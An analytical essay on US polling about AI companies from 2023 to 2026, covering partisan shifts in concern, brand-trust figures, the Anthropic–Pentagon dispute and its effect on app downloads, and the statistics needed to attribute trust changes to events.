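The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) shows that two opposite changes offset each other.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
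| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Democrats' concern did not change between 2023 and 2024, then rose ten points in the two years after Trump won back the presidency. That timing is consistent with party loyalty as a cause. The shift since 2023 is also largest at the ideological extremes, where people follow their party most closely. Concern rose 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell 14 among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly moved. But party loyalty cannot explain the large rise in concern between 2021 and 2023, because concern rose in both parties.

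Trust in AI brands changed in a similar way. Laughlin reports that Democrats' average net trust fell from just over 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The size of the Democratic fall is doubtful, because another chart in the same report puts Democrats at 10.9 for March and April together. Both numbers could be right only if Democrats' trust was about 14 in March and halved within a month.

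Even on the larger figure, a fall of nearly five points, Democrats account for only part of the 3.6-point national decline. If they are about a third of adults, their fall lowers the average by only about 1.6 points. Republicans barely changed, so independents must have fallen by around six points. Independents have no party leader to follow, so something besides party loyalty was probably at work.

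Most Republicans also distrust the companies on safety. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 whether they trusted technology companies developing AI to prioritise safety adequately. Among Republicans, 58% said they distrusted the companies on this, compared with 78% of Democrats. Demand Progress is a progressive campaign group, so its choice of question deserves some caution, but Anthropic, which had a different interest, also found in late 2025 that most questions about AI did not divide Americans much by party.

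Party loyalty and fear of AI have become hard to separate, because Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to fear AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI was bad for society. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A Democrat who distrusts OpenAI may be frightened of its models, or may dislike its president, Greg Brockman, for reportedly giving $25 million to a group that supports Trump. Disliking him for the donation is a reaction to his conduct as well as his politics. Age makes these causes even harder to separate, since young people lean Democratic and have their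 own worries about entry-level jobs.

### Why Anthropic ranks 15th in one poll and does badly in another

Comparing companies helps separate these causes, since someone who fears AI has as much reason to fear Anthropic's models as OpenAI's. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks America's best-known companies by reputation. Axios reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and that the gap was 12 points by 2026. Anthropic's gap was one point. Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI 68th.

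About 325 people rate each company. If some 130 of them belong to each party and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (both guesses), the margin of error on the change in a party gap is

1.96 × √(4 × 20² / 130) ≈ 6.9 points

The 11-point growth in OpenAI's gap is therefore probably real. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that every AI firm in the ranking except Anthropic had shifted to the right. Fear of AI can't explain that exception, but the companies' conduct or the way the parties treat particular companies might.

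However, these scores measure overall reputation, which includes trust but also matters such as a company's business trajectory and its relevance to people's lives (Axios, 2026). Harris also changed the formula in 2026, although it says this moved the average company's score by only 0.1 points.

The co/efficient poll gives nearly the opposite picture of Anthropic. In May 2026, voters' net ratings of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI were all between 20 and 42 points negative. The two polls asked different people. Harris takes ratings only from those who say they are very or somewhat familiar with a company, which in Anthropic's case excludes most Americans. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that only 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic in March, compared with 74% for OpenAI. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher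 among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with no education beyond high school. Harris weights its raters to match the population, which corrects the balance of parties, but the sample still includes only people familiar with the company.

Many of co/efficient's respondents, who gave Amodei a net rating of −33, were probably reacting to the words "AI company". In Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), a survey from the previous fortnight, half of adults were not familiar with him and another 24% felt neutral. Only 26% had a positive or negative view, so his net rating could not have been below −26. Either many people who gave co/efficient an opinion would have told Verasight they had none, or co/efficient's sample was much more hostile. Both may be true, since 68% of the voters co/efficient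 polled were more concerned than excited about AI.

The following calculation reconciles the two rankings. In Laughlin's figures, 17% of Americans trust Anthropic and 9% distrust it, which is a net score of +31 among the 26% with an opinion. Suppose a pollster presses the other 74% for an answer and they dislike AI companies in general by 40 points:

0.26 × 31 − 0.74 × 40 ≈ −22

People who know Anthropic could therefore think well of it even if it is unpopular with the electorate. Their opinions would depend mainly on the labs' conduct, and voters' opinions on general feelings about AI.

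### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the US government in early 2026 is the best available test of whether a lab's conduct changes opinion, because two rivals appeared to make opposite choices within a day. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic stressed that it had been the first to put a frontier model on the government's classified networks. But the company, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline for it to drop its refusal.

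Anthropic did not, and on 27 February the government ended the relationship. Trump called it a "Radical Left AI company", according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists limits close to the ones Anthropic had insisted on, and claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier classified contract. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of this. How readers judged the deal therefore depended heavily on whether they already thought OpenAI was candid.

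The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which keeps its products out of defence work. The company sued in two courts. In August a judge in California found that the government had retaliated unlawfully (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

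*US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the judges in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse tasks it needed done. Because people judge integrity by principles they accept, the same refusal could lead a civil libertarian to trust Anthropic more and a general to trust it less.

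#### Polls before and after

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, questioned 1,976 adults on 25 February, two days before the break. Only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard little or nothing. Among those aware of it, 50% thought penalising Anthropic would be government overreach (39% of Republicans and 57% of Democrats).

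Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. By then, 78% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans sided with Anthropic.

The 39% and the 14% come from polls that asked different questions, so they don't show that Trump's attack turned Republicans against Anthropic in a fortnight. A Republican could disagree with Anthropic and still think the punishment excessive. The 39% also covers only people who had heard of the dispute, while Change Research described it to everyone it polled and mentioned Hegseth by name. Neither poll asked how much people trusted Anthropic in general.

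#### Downloads and deletions

The usage figures are more precise. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. The table shows day-to-day changes in US downloads.

| App | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Average over the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT | +14% | −13% | +2% |
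| Gemini | +9% across both days | | +2% |

Over the two days, Claude's daily downloads roughly doubled (1.37 × 1.51 ≈ 2.07), while ChatGPT's ended about where they started (1.14 × 0.87 ≈ 0.99). Downloads of Gemini, whose owner was not involved, rose only a little. Nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on the Saturday as on the Friday. That increase is too large to be an ordinary fluctuation, so some of them must have been reacting to OpenAI's deal.

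Lee doesn't give the number of deletions, though, and four times a small number may still be small. ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily American users than the week before, and its mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. Claude had also been climbing Apple's US chart for a month. It was 124th on 28 January, and Digiday's *In graphic detail* notes that it had spent most of February around the top 20. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising that month had mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. The dispute can explain the last part of Claude's climb to first place, but not most of it.

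Digiday also publishes scores from Pulsar, a firm that analyses online conversation. After the break, Anthropic's positivity score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 and OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's loss was more than twice Anthropic's gain, though the scores cover only people who post about the subject online.

In the same week, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, but this did not visibly slow the rush to Claude. Digiday's explanation is that the public responded to the fight it could see. Conduct can affect trust only when people hear about it, and a confrontation with the president is easier to follow than a revised safety policy. Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier were more sceptical, arguing in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) that the episode did not make one AI company more ethical than another.

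### What it takes to credit an event

Showing that an event changed trust in a lab requires the same question asked before and after the event, a comparison company the event did not affect, and no other event in the same weeks that could have had the same effect. The event's estimated effect is the change in trust in the lab minus the change in trust in the comparison company, which removes anything that affected both.

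Whether the dispute appears to have helped Anthropic can depend on which company it is compared with. In Laughlin's figures, Anthropic's net trust rose 1.4 points in the year to April 2026, while OpenAI's fell 2.2 and Gemini's rose 6.0. Anthropic therefore gained 3.6 points relative to OpenAI but lost 4.6 relative to Gemini. Both comparisons are flawed. OpenAI was part of the dispute, so subtracting its change mixes harm to OpenAI with benefit to Anthropic, and Gemini had been gaining steadily for unrelated reasons. The figures also cover a full year, which is far too long to isolate the effect of an event that lasted a weekend.

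Anthropic's 1.4-point rise may be chance. Morning Consult interviews at most 5,000 people a month about each brand, so the margin of error on Anthropic's change is at least about two points. The standard error of net trust is √((p + q − (p − q)²) / n), where p is the share who trust a company, q is the share who distrust it, and n is the sample size.

A large effect on a few people would be just as hard to detect. If net trust in Anthropic rose by 20 points among the 12% who had heard a lot about the dispute, the national figure would rise by 2.4 points. A pollster would need about 3,400 respondents before the event and another 3,400 after it to distinguish that rise from sampling error. More people heard about the dispute after the government acted, so the true effect could have been larger.

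The Axios Harris ranking doesn't solve the problem. Its interviews ran from 13 February to 3 March, so only the last four days followed the break. The dispute may have contributed to Anthropic's 15th place, but Anthropic had never been in the ranking before (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score for comparison.

#### Project Maven

Google faced a similar controversy in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees petitioned Google to stay out of the business of war. Google declined to renew the contract and then pledged not to use AI in weapons, as OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) recounts. Google has since dropped the pledge.

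Zhang and Dafoe were polling the public the week Google published its pledge. Google's score for managing AI was about the same as those of Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, so there is no sign that Maven had hurt Google or that the pledge had helped it, perhaps because few people outside the industry had noticed. But nobody had asked the same question before the petition, so we can't tell whether Google's score had changed.

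The two cases also provide different evidence about a lab's motives. Google gave way to its staff, so its decision was stronger evidence of employees' power than of managers' principles. Anthropic's managers refused a customer who could punish them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led Maven, wrote in 2026 that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic's position than he had been to Google's.

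### The turn in late 2025

Morning Consult's average for ten AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then fell. Laughlin says the decline coincided with bad headlines about deepfakes, layoffs attributed to AI, and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. The evidence doesn't establish that these headlines caused the decline.

The series does have measurements on both sides. If 700 different people rated each brand, the margin of error on a change in the ten-brand average would be about two points, so a fall from 12.1 to 8.5 is probably real. Measuring from the highest month in the series may still exaggerate the size of the fall, because chance is likely to have pushed that month's figure up.

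The comparisons give less support to the idea that headlines caused the decline. Republicans could read about the same layoffs and deepfakes, yet their trust held steady. Trust in Gemini rose over the year, although Google makes image generators and chatbots too. Some of the dates don't fit either. In August 2025 the Raines sued OpenAI over their son's death, and average trust went on rising for two months. Grok's flood of sexualised images began in the last days of December, after the decline had started, so it could have prolonged the decline but not started it.

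Many other events are also possible causes. OpenAI completed its restructuring in the month of the peak, and critics of the labs were increasingly linking them to Trump. In a December poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, voters thought by two to one that his administration was too close to those companies. The link to Trump would explain better than layoffs why Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

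Net trust may also have fallen without anyone changing their mind. In March and April 2026, 25% of Americans trusted the average brand and 17% distrusted it. If 25% also trusted it in October and 13% distrusted it, net trust would have fallen from 12 to 8 because 4% of Americans went from no opinion to a bad one. Readers could check this if Morning Consult published the monthly shares of trust, distrust and "no opinion" instead of only the difference.

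A cause is easier to identify for a single company. Trust in xAI fell 5.5 points in the year to April 2026, the largest fall of the ten brands and well beyond sampling error if about 1,000 people rated it each time. The Grok images gave people an obvious reason to trust it less. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described the incident and asked how people felt, outrage was the most common response, and reactions did not split along the usual political lines. But 13% said they had not heard of the incident, and Musk's politics had also been turning people against him all year.
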